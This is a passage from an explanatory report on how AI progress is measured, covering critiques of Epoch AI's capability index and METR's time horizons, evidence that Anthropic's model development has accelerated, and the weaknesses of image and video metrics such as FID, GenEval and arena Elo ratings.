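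METR defends the trend by citing its follow-up work in other fields, where it found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. If progress on messy work follows the same curve a few doublings behind, the graph still gives useful information about it. That is plausible for work with answers that a computer can check, since developers can train models directly on it. There is much less evidence for work that requires judgement. November's results are poor, but they cover only one date, so we can't tell from them whether models are catching up.

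### Whether the units mean anything

Lewis raises a more basic objection that would apply even if every task were realistic and every measurement exact. To say how fast something improves, we need an interval scale, on which a step of a given size represents the same change everywhere, as a degree does on a thermometer. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is on such a scale. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it wouldn't make sense to call them 50% better.

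The distances between models on the Epoch index depend on the S-curve. Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 95% on one benchmark. Under the S-curve, the capability gap between the second and third models is almost twice the gap between the first and second. If capability rose in a straight line with the score, the two gaps would be about equal. The data barely favour either assumption. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the straight line explained 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve.

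Lewis concedes that this choice affects the details more than the overall picture. He worries more that researchers write benchmarks to suit the models available at the time. If models began to improve more slowly while each new test covered a narrower range of ability, scores on each test would still rise quickly. The statistical fit can detect such a slowdown only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models and little else. Even a scale that perfectly measured success on benchmark questions might be a distorted measure of the abilities people care about.

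Lewis argues that part of the exponential curve in time horizons comes from how long people take on tasks, and would appear even if AI improved at a constant pace. On this account, the time people need grows explosively as a task gets harder for them, so the time horizon is less safe than it looks, even though minutes are real units. A child may need a minute for a multiplication that an adult does in a second, and an untrained adult may need weeks for a problem that a doctoral student solves in an afternoon. Few would say the gaps in mathematical ability are as large as the gaps in time. Studies of human test-takers also find that completion times vary by multiples.

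His most striking example uses METR's figures for two consecutive Claude models. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the newer model added 426 minutes, more than all earlier progress combined. But Lewis also finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about 6% more of METR's tasks. By that conversion, Opus 4.6 gained about 8 percentage points over Opus 4.5.

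Anything that more than doubles grows by more than its entire previous total, as a company's sales sometimes do, so the arithmetic is less damning than it sounds. The example is a problem only for people who treat minutes as amounts of capability. METR does not do this, but people often do when they point to the horizon graph and say that "AI" is growing exponentially.

Lewis applies the same reasoning to a mismatch between the index and public reaction. Many people were less impressed by the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but Ho and colleagues calculated that the later step was possibly twice as large. They suggested that the releases in between softened the impact, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks there may be nothing to explain, since the sizes of both steps come from the assumptions behind the index. If so, the mismatch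 isn't evidence that the public underreacted to GPT-5 or that the index is wrong.

### What the defenders say

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, and says that in theory a 10-point rise should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. It adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index. When the index launched, for instance, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

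That relationship goes some way towards reconciling the two graphs. Ho and colleagues fitted a simple equation to models that had both measures:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own results. Across models, it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A steady rise in C corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, so reports of steady progress on the index and exponential progress on the horizon may describe the same improvement.

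Similar replies appear under the forum copy of Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. One commenter is "pretty certain" that the two measures express the same thing in different units. Another claims that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. A third questions the comparison with temperature. Temperature scales also took a long time to settle, because thermometers based on different physical effects are made to agree at two points but can differ in between. Scientists dealt with this by checking whether a scale predicted outcomes they cared about. By that test, the index and the horizon deserve some trust, since each predicts the other fairly well, but both depend largely on the same kind of self-contained, checkable task.

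Part of Lewis's objection can also be tested. METR's formula assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated how difficulty rises with human time from the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty rose at a nearly constant rate with each tenfold increase in length over most of the range, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

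Leading models crossed most of that flat stretch between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1, with a horizon of about 40. Anyone amazed by that tenfold rise was partly reacting to a quirk in how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Fithian's correction makes the horizon a better measure of success on METR's tasks, but it can't establish how that success relates to general capability.

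### Claims that need only an ordering

If Lewis is right, the index and the horizon still rank models, which is enough to support many useful claims. Researchers can say that one model beats another when the gap is larger than the noise, and when a model set a new record.

A lead can also be measured in months. If the best open model reaches an index score in June that the best closed model reached the previous December, the open model is six months behind. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change that lag, because the models still reached the same score on the same dates. In late 2025, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another on the original scale. At the going rate of 0.55 units a year, that was a spread of four or five months.

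Changing the scale doesn't change the surprisal of a result under a recorded probability forecast. If a forecaster gave a 10% chance that some model would have a horizon above ten hours by March, and one does, the surprisal is 3.3 bits whether the graph shows minutes, logarithms or ranks. But the size of a miss does depend on the scale. If the forecast was five hours and the result was ten hours, the error is five hours on a linear scale and one doubling on a logarithmic scale. A forecast of five minutes and a result of ten minutes is also an error of one doubling, but of only five minutes.

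Ranking models by capability also lets us compare the sizes of a few advances. The advance from GPT-2 to GPT-5 must be larger than the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because the first includes the second. But the ranking alone can't show whether the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Claims that progress is speeding up are the most vulnerable to changes in the size of a scale's units. Both measures show a steeper slope from 2024, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that Anthropic has climbed the index about twice as fast since October 2025. Each claim can be true of the index or the horizon, but extending it to AI capability in general requires some reason to think that the units stayed the same size throughout.

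Lewis would rather argue about specific effects, and he considers economic figures the least bad summary because money measures something people care about. Revenue also has equal units and a true zero. But one commenter pointed out that extrapolating Anthropic's revenue growth would make the company as large as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

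## Evidence on whether progress has sped up

Researchers have reported two accelerations. In 2024 the best public models began to improve about twice as fast on several measures, and since October 2025 the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models seems to have roughly doubled again. The evidence for the first acceleration is public, and Lewis suspects that the acceleration reflects a change in the tests. The evidence for the second is Anthropic's internal data, most of which outsiders can't see.

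### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in its own capabilities index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. It used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a constant doubling time gives a straight line and only a shrinking doubling time counts as acceleration.

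Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a specific date.

Curves with more adjustable parameters nearly always fit past results more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the results of the earliest AI models, compared the curve's predictions with the results of later models, then added the next model and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the last model used in each fit. It also checked whether leaving out any single model would change which curve ranked first.

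Other fits predicted better than the single straight line on three of the four measures. Across those three, the two separate lines predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher than other models and then improving two to three times as fast. But on each measure, some of the curves that keep bending upwards did about as well. Two straight lines imply that the pace changed once and then held steady, while a curve that keeps bending upwards implies that next year's gain will be larger than this year's.

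Later data support a steady pace, at least for public models. In an update using scores up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the top score among reasoning models had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year. By its figures, the pace was 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

WeirdML was the only measure in the April study that showed no speed-up, as a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained models for the test's conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a speed-up could easily go undetected. The other three measures draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models directly. Progress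 may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### Why Epoch AI's slopes differ

People quote two pairs of slopes for Epoch AI's index, one from Epoch AI's analysis of data up to December 2025 and the other from the September 2026 update.

| | Earlier analysis | September 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| First model | December 2021 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| How it divides the models | By date, at 8 April 2024 | Reasoning models and others |
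| Do the two lines have to meet? | Yes | No |
| Slower slope, points a year | 8.3 | 6 |
| Faster slope, points a year | 15.5 | 14 |

Much of the gap between 8.3 and 6 comes from the analyses' different starting points. The index rose steeply leading up to GPT-4 and then hardly moved for a year. The earlier analysis includes that rise, but the update starts after it.

The analyses also differ in how they handle the arrival of reasoning models. When o1-mini came out, the update's line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The other analysis fits two lines that have to meet, so it can only approximate such a jump with a steeper second slope or an earlier bend. This may be why its best-fitting bend fell five months before the first reasoning model.

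The earlier analysis is imprecise because it used only 17 record-setting models. Its 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its data at random, the bent line scored better than the straight one 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the scoring rule. Some acceleration is therefore likely, but the data don't support a claim as exact as "progress doubled in April 2024." The analysis also didn't compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve.

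Reasoning models may not be the whole cause either. Among models that don't reason at length, the record rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in less than 11 months to GPT-4.5. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that rivals needed a year to catch up, or its score, which has a wide margin of error, may be too high. Companies were also expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. The tests may also have changed.

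### Whether newer tests created the bend

Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and Lewis notes that most of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. By his calculation, the new benchmarks also separate better models from worse ones more sharply than older benchmarks do. Their slopes in the index's formula are on average about 1.5 times as steep, or about twice as steep if he removes the penalty that Epoch AI puts on extreme values.

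Steeper slopes alone needn't distort the index, because the calculation estimates them and allows for them. But new tests can distort it if they also measure something different. Suppose models steadily gain 2 units a year in mathematics and 1 unit a year in everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by 1.5 units a year. If new tests raise the weight of mathematics to 80%, the index starts rising by 1.8 units a year, although models aren't improving any faster at anything. Lewis thinks something like this happened when researchers began to give reasoning tests to reasoning models.

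Lewis makes a similar argument about the time horizon. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are single small steps in software work, and most of the others require many steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 99%, its success rate on ten steps in a row rises from about 60% to about 90%. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore produce rapid improvement on long tasks. He finds that the trend in METR's scores bends around the time models had mastered the short tasks and began to improve on the long ones.

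If he is right, the index and the time horizon both appear to speed up in 2024 because they share a flaw, so their agreement is weak evidence that progress sped up. WeirdML shows no speed-up, which he would expect because it is a single test with a fairly shallow slope. Epoch AI's explanation also predicts this, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

Lewis describes his evidence as far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if the new tests do separate models more sharply and the index corrects for this properly. Older tests may look less sharp only because most of the models in the data are recent and score near those tests' ceilings. He also looked up some of the benchmarks' release dates himself and expects he made errors.

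His argument is stronger against the index than against the time horizon. A change in the mix of tests can make an index rise faster even if no ability is improving faster. But a model that goes from 60% to 90% on ten-step jobs has become far more useful, even if its success rate on each step rose only slightly. Calling the resulting acceleration in the time horizon an artefact assumes that success on single steps is what should be measured.

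The horizon's faster growth has also lasted. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first report suggested a doubling every three to five months since 2024, based on only six data points. The horizon rose from about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 3.3 months. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, but even five hours, the bottom of METR's range, gives a doubling every 4.7 months. The faster growth is therefore unlikely to have come only from models passing through the range between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly harder. It is still consistent with Lewis's explanation, which predicts that growth stays fast for as long as models are working through long tasks.

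### What could tell the explanations apart

The most direct check would be to rebuild the index using only benchmarks that existed before 2024. If the bend disappeared, the newer tests probably caused it. Lewis didn't try this because the data are already sparse, and discarding most of them could hide a real bend. Many old tests are also too easy for recent models. For a cleaner check, researchers would need to give every model since GPT-3.5 a new test with questions ranging from very easy to very hard and the same mix of subjects at every difficulty.

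A second index could leave out mathematics and code. An acceleration in 2024 on that index would be hard to attribute to a shift towards reasoning tests. Epoch AI wants to add benchmarks from other fields but has found few that cover a long enough range of models. METR could fit its time-horizon trend to long tasks alone. A straight line through both periods would support Lewis, but models from before 2024 failed so many of the long tasks that the early part of the line would be very uncertain.

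Revenue is a possible measure of progress that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions. According to Todd, the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even without either company speeding up.

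### Claude Mythos Preview

The next possible break in the trend came in spring 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, which includes internal benchmarks. On that version, a straight line through the earlier frontier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, puts the gain at more than eight months of progress in two months, while another reading of Anthropic's figures puts it at six months of progress in 2.2 months.

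This could plausibly have been a one-off. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview was in a new, larger class of model than Anthropic's Opus series. A company that suddenly uses much more computing power on one model gets a jump, then returns to its old pace unless it can keep increasing computing power that quickly. Forecasting AI Futures also suggested that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch AI's independent ones. Some outsiders who placed the model on the public index thought it was close to the trend.

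Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, scored just 1 point above the old line. This is weak evidence about whether Mythos sped up the company's research, though some readers took it as a sign that it hadn't. Mythos Preview came out soon before Opus 4.7 and had little time to affect its development, and Opus 4.7 wasn't Anthropic's most capable model.

A single jump can also look like a lasting change of pace. If Anthropic had returned to 13.6 points a year straight after Mythos Preview, it would have gained about 19 points over the year, or 1.4 times the old rate. A line fitted through all of that year's models could rise at about 1.6 times the old rate, because a jump in the middle tilts the whole line. Only later models could show whether the pace had really changed, and by the summer Anthropic was not releasing its best ones.

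### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got to see those models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, covers work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's description, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, records of code output and about 15 interviews with key employees. In a few cases it withheld information as too sensitive.

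METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Its researchers disagreed about how to read the evidence.

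The comparison period begins in March 2024 and falls almost entirely after Epoch AI's estimated 2024 bend, so whatever caused that bend can't explain this doubling. A similar problem could still affect Anthropic's index, because it concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gives this as one reason the figure may be too high. Another is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. The figure could also prove too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

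Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR raised the estimate to 1.9 times by adding newer models that were not yet public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies these models by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The newer models make that much harder to believe, though the low end of METR's interval doesn't quite rule it out.

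Epoch AI's public index offers a partial check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's benchmarks. Anthropic's best public score on the index rose by 13 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. This comparison is rough because it uses only three models, but it shows that Anthropic's acceleration isn't confined to tests it chose.

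### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's use of computing power kept growing, but no faster than before. That also weakens the idea that Mythos Preview began a temporary burst of spending. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

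Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Those with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same factor.

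A large speedup on some research tasks can produce a much smaller speedup overall. A researcher who works 12 times as fast on half of her job, and no faster on the other half, finishes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. If she also has to wait for computers to run her experiments, the company gains even less.

Self-reports have problems even as measures of individual productivity. In a survey METR published in May 2026, people typically said that AI tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 (METR, 2026). METR expects the speed figures to overstate the gain in value, and suspects that even the value figures are too high. It had also criticised Anthropic's survey of 16 employees that spring.

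Code output is a more objective measure, but it needs just as much interpretation. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled that output. Others at METR disagree with him, and AI-written code may well be longer than it needs to be.

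Anthropic's own estimate was lower. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). This does not directly contradict METR's doubling. If 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 comes from AI, the rate without AI's contribution would be about 1.2, and AI multiplies it by about 1.6. Still, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration.

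### The redactions

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was still free to publish its conclusions and to disclose how much they relied on the removed evidence. It concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, but the cuts leave readers with better evidence on whether Anthropic's benchmark scores began rising faster than on why. METR takes no payment for such work,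 although AI companies have given it free access to their models.

### Whether other companies sped up

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. Google DeepMind's public models show no similar speed-up on Epoch AI's index. Their best score rose by about 13 points a year from Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, then by about 6 a year to Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. The second figure may understate the company's research progress, because Flash models are its smaller, cheaper ones and the index leaves out any stronger models the company hasn't released.

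Anthropic also started from behind, so part of its speed-up may have been catching up. Every reasoning model that set a record on Epoch AI's index before June 2026 came from OpenAI or Google. Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below the trend for record-setting models when it came out in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 was slightly above it. A company that catches up improves faster than the frontier while it does so, even if the frontier's pace doesn't change. Catching up can't fully explain the speed-up if Anthropic's unreleased models have kept up the faster pace since it took the lead, but outsiders have the least information about those models.

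### What public releases leave out

In the summer of 2026, public models and METR's findings suggested opposite conclusions about the pace of progress. No public model in Epoch AI's data beat Claude Fable 5 between 9 June and 1 September. By the end of August, the record score was about 2.5 points below the trend line, or two months behind it. That gap is within the normal scatter, but someone watching only public models might have suspected a slowdown. During those months, Anthropic finished training Model 2 and was working on its successors.

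The quiet summer also lowers Anthropic's measured pace. The company's best public score rose by 22 points a year up to the day Claude Fable 5 came out, but by 17 points a year up to 1 September, because Anthropic released no better public model in between.

The timing of companies' releases can also make progress look faster than it is. If several companies released long-delayed models at once, public scores would rise quickly even if research had slowed by then.

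Adding internal models fixes these problems only if researchers date every model in the same way. Suppose a laboratory improves at a constant rate, finishes two models twelve months apart, and releases the first three months after finishing it. If a researcher dates the first model by its release and the second, which is still unreleased, by the end of its training, the two appear nine months apart and the laboratory seems to have sped up by a third.

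## How generated images and videos are scored

A classifier can be scored by matching its answers to labels, but a prompt like "a dining table" has no single correct picture. Researchers therefore compare a large batch of generated images with a batch of real ones, check whether each image contains what the prompt describes, or ask people which of two images they prefer. For video, they can also film a real event and compare the footage with a model's prediction of it. These methods often rank models differently, and some large improvements have not shown up in the automatic scores.

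### Fréchet Inception Distance

The usual score for the quality of generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which *CADMA* (2026) still describes as the dominant benchmark. It compares two sets of images, normally thousands of real photographs and thousands of generated pictures. Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and a formula then compares the two sets of numbers:

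FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Here μ_r and μ_g are the averages for the real and generated images. Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, which record how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better.

With only one number per image, the formula becomes (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the number is brightness, and real photographs have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. A generator whose images are slightly too bright, with an average of 11 and the same standard deviation, has a distance of 1. So does a generator whose images have the right average but too little variety, with a standard deviation of 2. *CADMA* objects that a better FID score doesn't show whether a model's images became more realistic or more varied.

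Averages and covariances also describe a set of numbers completely only if the numbers follow a bell curve. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) applied three statistical tests to the Inception numbers for 30,000 real photographs, and all three ruled out a bell curve. The paper then took two identical clouds of points on a plane, split one into four clumps, and moved the clumps apart while keeping that cloud's overall average and covariance fixed. The two clouds soon looked very different, but the formula still gave a distance of zero between them.

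FID can misrank actual pictures too. Muse, an image generator from Google, refines each picture in steps, and Jayasumana and colleagues made a worse version by stopping it early. They showed raters pairs of images for 1,633 prompts. Raters preferred the full version's image 92.5% of the time and the early-stopped version's 6.9% of the time, yet the early-stopped version had the better FID, 18.4 against 21.4. The study compared only two versions of one model, so it doesn't show how often FID fails this badly.

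Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran a much broader test with 41 models. More than 1,000 paid participants judged images one at a time as real or generated, giving 207,000 answers. The study counted a model as more realistic the more often people mistook its images for real ones. Most of the models were either generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real, or diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. On three of the four image collections, people found the diffusion models' images the most realistic, but GANs often had better FIDs. On the fourth, a collection of faces, the two families were about level.

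The disagreement between FID and people's judgements seems to come mainly from the Inception network. In pictures of faces, the regions that most influenced FID were typically outside the face. When Stein and colleagues replaced Inception with DINOv2, a newer network trained on images without labels, the scores agreed much better with people's judgements. They also checked whether less varied images justified the diffusion models' worse FIDs, and found that variety didn't explain the disagreement.

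Image generation moved from GANs to diffusion models in the early 2020s, so a graph of FID records probably understates progress during those years. FID scores from different papers also may not be comparable. *TRIG* (2026) cites findings that resizing or compressing the images changes FID, and that the score is biased by an amount that depends on the model.

Fréchet Video Distance applies the same idea to video. Motamed, Culp and colleagues point out in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) that the metric captures the overall statistics of a set of videos but doesn't penalise physically implausible events. A clip in which a ball rolls through a wall can still have typical colours and amounts of movement.

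### GenEval and the drift of its judge

FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt, so a model could score well even if it drew cats when asked for dogs. *GenEval* (2023) tests whether models follow instructions, using 553 prompts that ask for one or two common objects, sometimes with a colour, a number or a position. An object detector, a program that finds and outlines things in pictures, checks whether the right objects are there. A second program identifies their colours, and a simple geometric calculation determines whether one object is to the left of another. When GenEval came out, its automatic scoring agreed with people on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the people were unanimous.

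The detector had been trained on ordinary photographs, in which a dining table usually has chairs or people around it. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the detector recognises the dining table in a 2022 model's image but labels the one in a 2025 model's image a bench. To find out how common such mistakes had become, the researchers had three people judge every image from eight models, more than 23,000 judgements in total. The results table shows five of the models.

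| Model | Released | Score from GenEval's judge | Score from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2025 | 75.4% | 93.1% |

From the oldest model to the newest, the automatic judge's scores rose by 31 points, while human scores rose by 51. On the S-curve formula's capability scale, with α at 1, the gains are 1.3 and 2.9 units, so the judge missed more than half of the improvement. The judge also scored Qwen-Image six points above Gemini, although people scored the two almost equally. Kamath and colleagues note that papers often report gains of 2 or 3 points over the previous best model, which is far less than the judge's error.

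The drift also hid the benchmark's saturation. Many image systems now expand a short prompt into a detailed description before drawing. With expanded prompts, the four newest models in the study satisfied people on 95% to 97% of the prompts, but the automatic judge scored them at only 80% to 87%. One of the four, Flux.1-dev, dates from August 2024, so GenEval was close to its ceiling for more than a year before the study appeared.

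Some researchers still use the old judge, GenEval's official detector. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) scores images with it. *EPIC* (2026) reports an original GenEval score but reasonably treats it as secondary. In that paper, GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that the old judge had failed and accepted 190 of them. The review relied on another AI model instead of people, and it covered only failed images, so it couldn't find any that the old judge had wrongly passed.

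GenEval 2 has 800 harder prompts, such as one for seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. Each prompt has three to ten parts, which can be objects, attributes, numbers or relations. Qwen-Image did best in the human scoring, getting 85.3% of the parts right but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

Those two figures describe much the same ability. If every part were equally hard and errors were independent, a model that got 85.3% of parts right would complete 62% of three-part prompts, 20% of ten-part prompts and about 38% of the whole set. If it then improved to 95% of parts, its success on ten-part prompts would triple to 60%, the same effect Lewis describes in METR's multi-step tasks. Real errors are less evenly spread, and models did worst on counting, positions and actions such as chasing.

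GenEval 2's judge is a general-purpose model that answers questions about the picture, and such judges drift too. Kamath and colleagues tested three versions of one, released between August 2024 and September 2025. When they asked each version a single question about the whole prompt, its answers matched human judgments well for image models older than itself and less well for newer ones. Asking a separate question about each part of the prompt reduced the problem, but they warn that this method may also drift over time.

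### Blind votes and Elo ratings

People can judge qualities that no checklist covers, such as whether a picture looks good. On a preference arena, a website for comparing models, a visitor sees two results for the same prompt without knowing which models made them, and votes for the better one. The site then calculates a rating for each model, using a system like the Elo ratings of chess players. For models A and B with ratings R_A and R_B:

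chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

This is the same S-curve, with the opponent's rating in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Leaving ties aside, A should win 64% of the votes between the two with a 100-point lead, 76% with a 200-point lead, and 91% with a 400-point lead.

IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2, released in April, had a rating of 1,339 on the Artificial Analysis image arena in September. Its lead over second place was the largest the arena had recorded. Google's Nano Banana 2 was fifth, with 1,254. By the rating formula, voters would prefer GPT Image 2's picture to Nano Banana 2's only about 62% of the time.

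Many leads are much smaller. In February 2026, xAI's Grok Imagine led an arena for models that turn pictures into videos with 1,402 points, one more than Google's Veo 3.1, according to InfoCity's *xAI-ın Grok Imagine modeli şəkildən video yaratmada rəqiblərini geridə qoydu* (2026). A one-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.1%, so the two models were practically level, even though a headline could truthfully say that Grok had beaten Veo.

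The rankings change quickly. In October 2025, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranked first of 26 models on LMArena's image board, according to 明報's *騰訊混元圖像3.0 全球「盲測」居首* (2025). By the end of November 2026, the highest-ranked Chinese image model on the site, now called Arena, was ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 in 11th place, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), so Hunyuan Image 3.0 had dropped out of the top ten. Alibaba's video model Wan 3.0 entered the video board in the top three in early September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), and was eighth by mid-November, according to IT之家's ranking for that week. These falls show that rivals released models that voters liked better, but not how much better, since models several places apart can differ by only a few points.

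Ratings are a poor guide to how far the whole field has moved. As on Epoch AI's index, the zero is arbitrary, so different sites can give the same model different numbers. GPT Image 2 has 1,339 points on Artificial Analysis and 506 on LLM Stats. Suppose three companies have models rated 1,200, 1,250 and 1,300, and each releases a successor that beats its old model 76% of the time. The successors will be rated 200 points higher if the old models stay in the pool, but they could get the same three ratings as the old models if the site removes those and starts again.

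Keeping old models therefore makes it possible to measure progress as a win rate. For text models, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) does this using 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena, an earlier name for LMArena's text board. It estimates that a typical model from August 2024 would score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, a difference of about 220 Elo points. For image models, such a figure would still reflect only what voters care about. If two models both follow the prompt perfectly, people choose between them by taste, and further gains in accuracy don't affect the votes.

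Asking people whether a result is good, instead of which result is better, would not solve the problem. Visitors to Chatbot Arena could also vote that both answers were bad, and for pairs of models that had not changed, the share of such votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Chen and colleagues found the same trend among individual voters, while the stronger model's share of the other votes stayed flat throughout 2024, so voters had become harder to please. Across the whole site, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Anyone who relied on those votes would have seen no progress, although the models improved a great deal. Nobody has shown the same for images, but there is little reason to expect that people judging images don't also become harder to please.

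### Realistic video and correct physics

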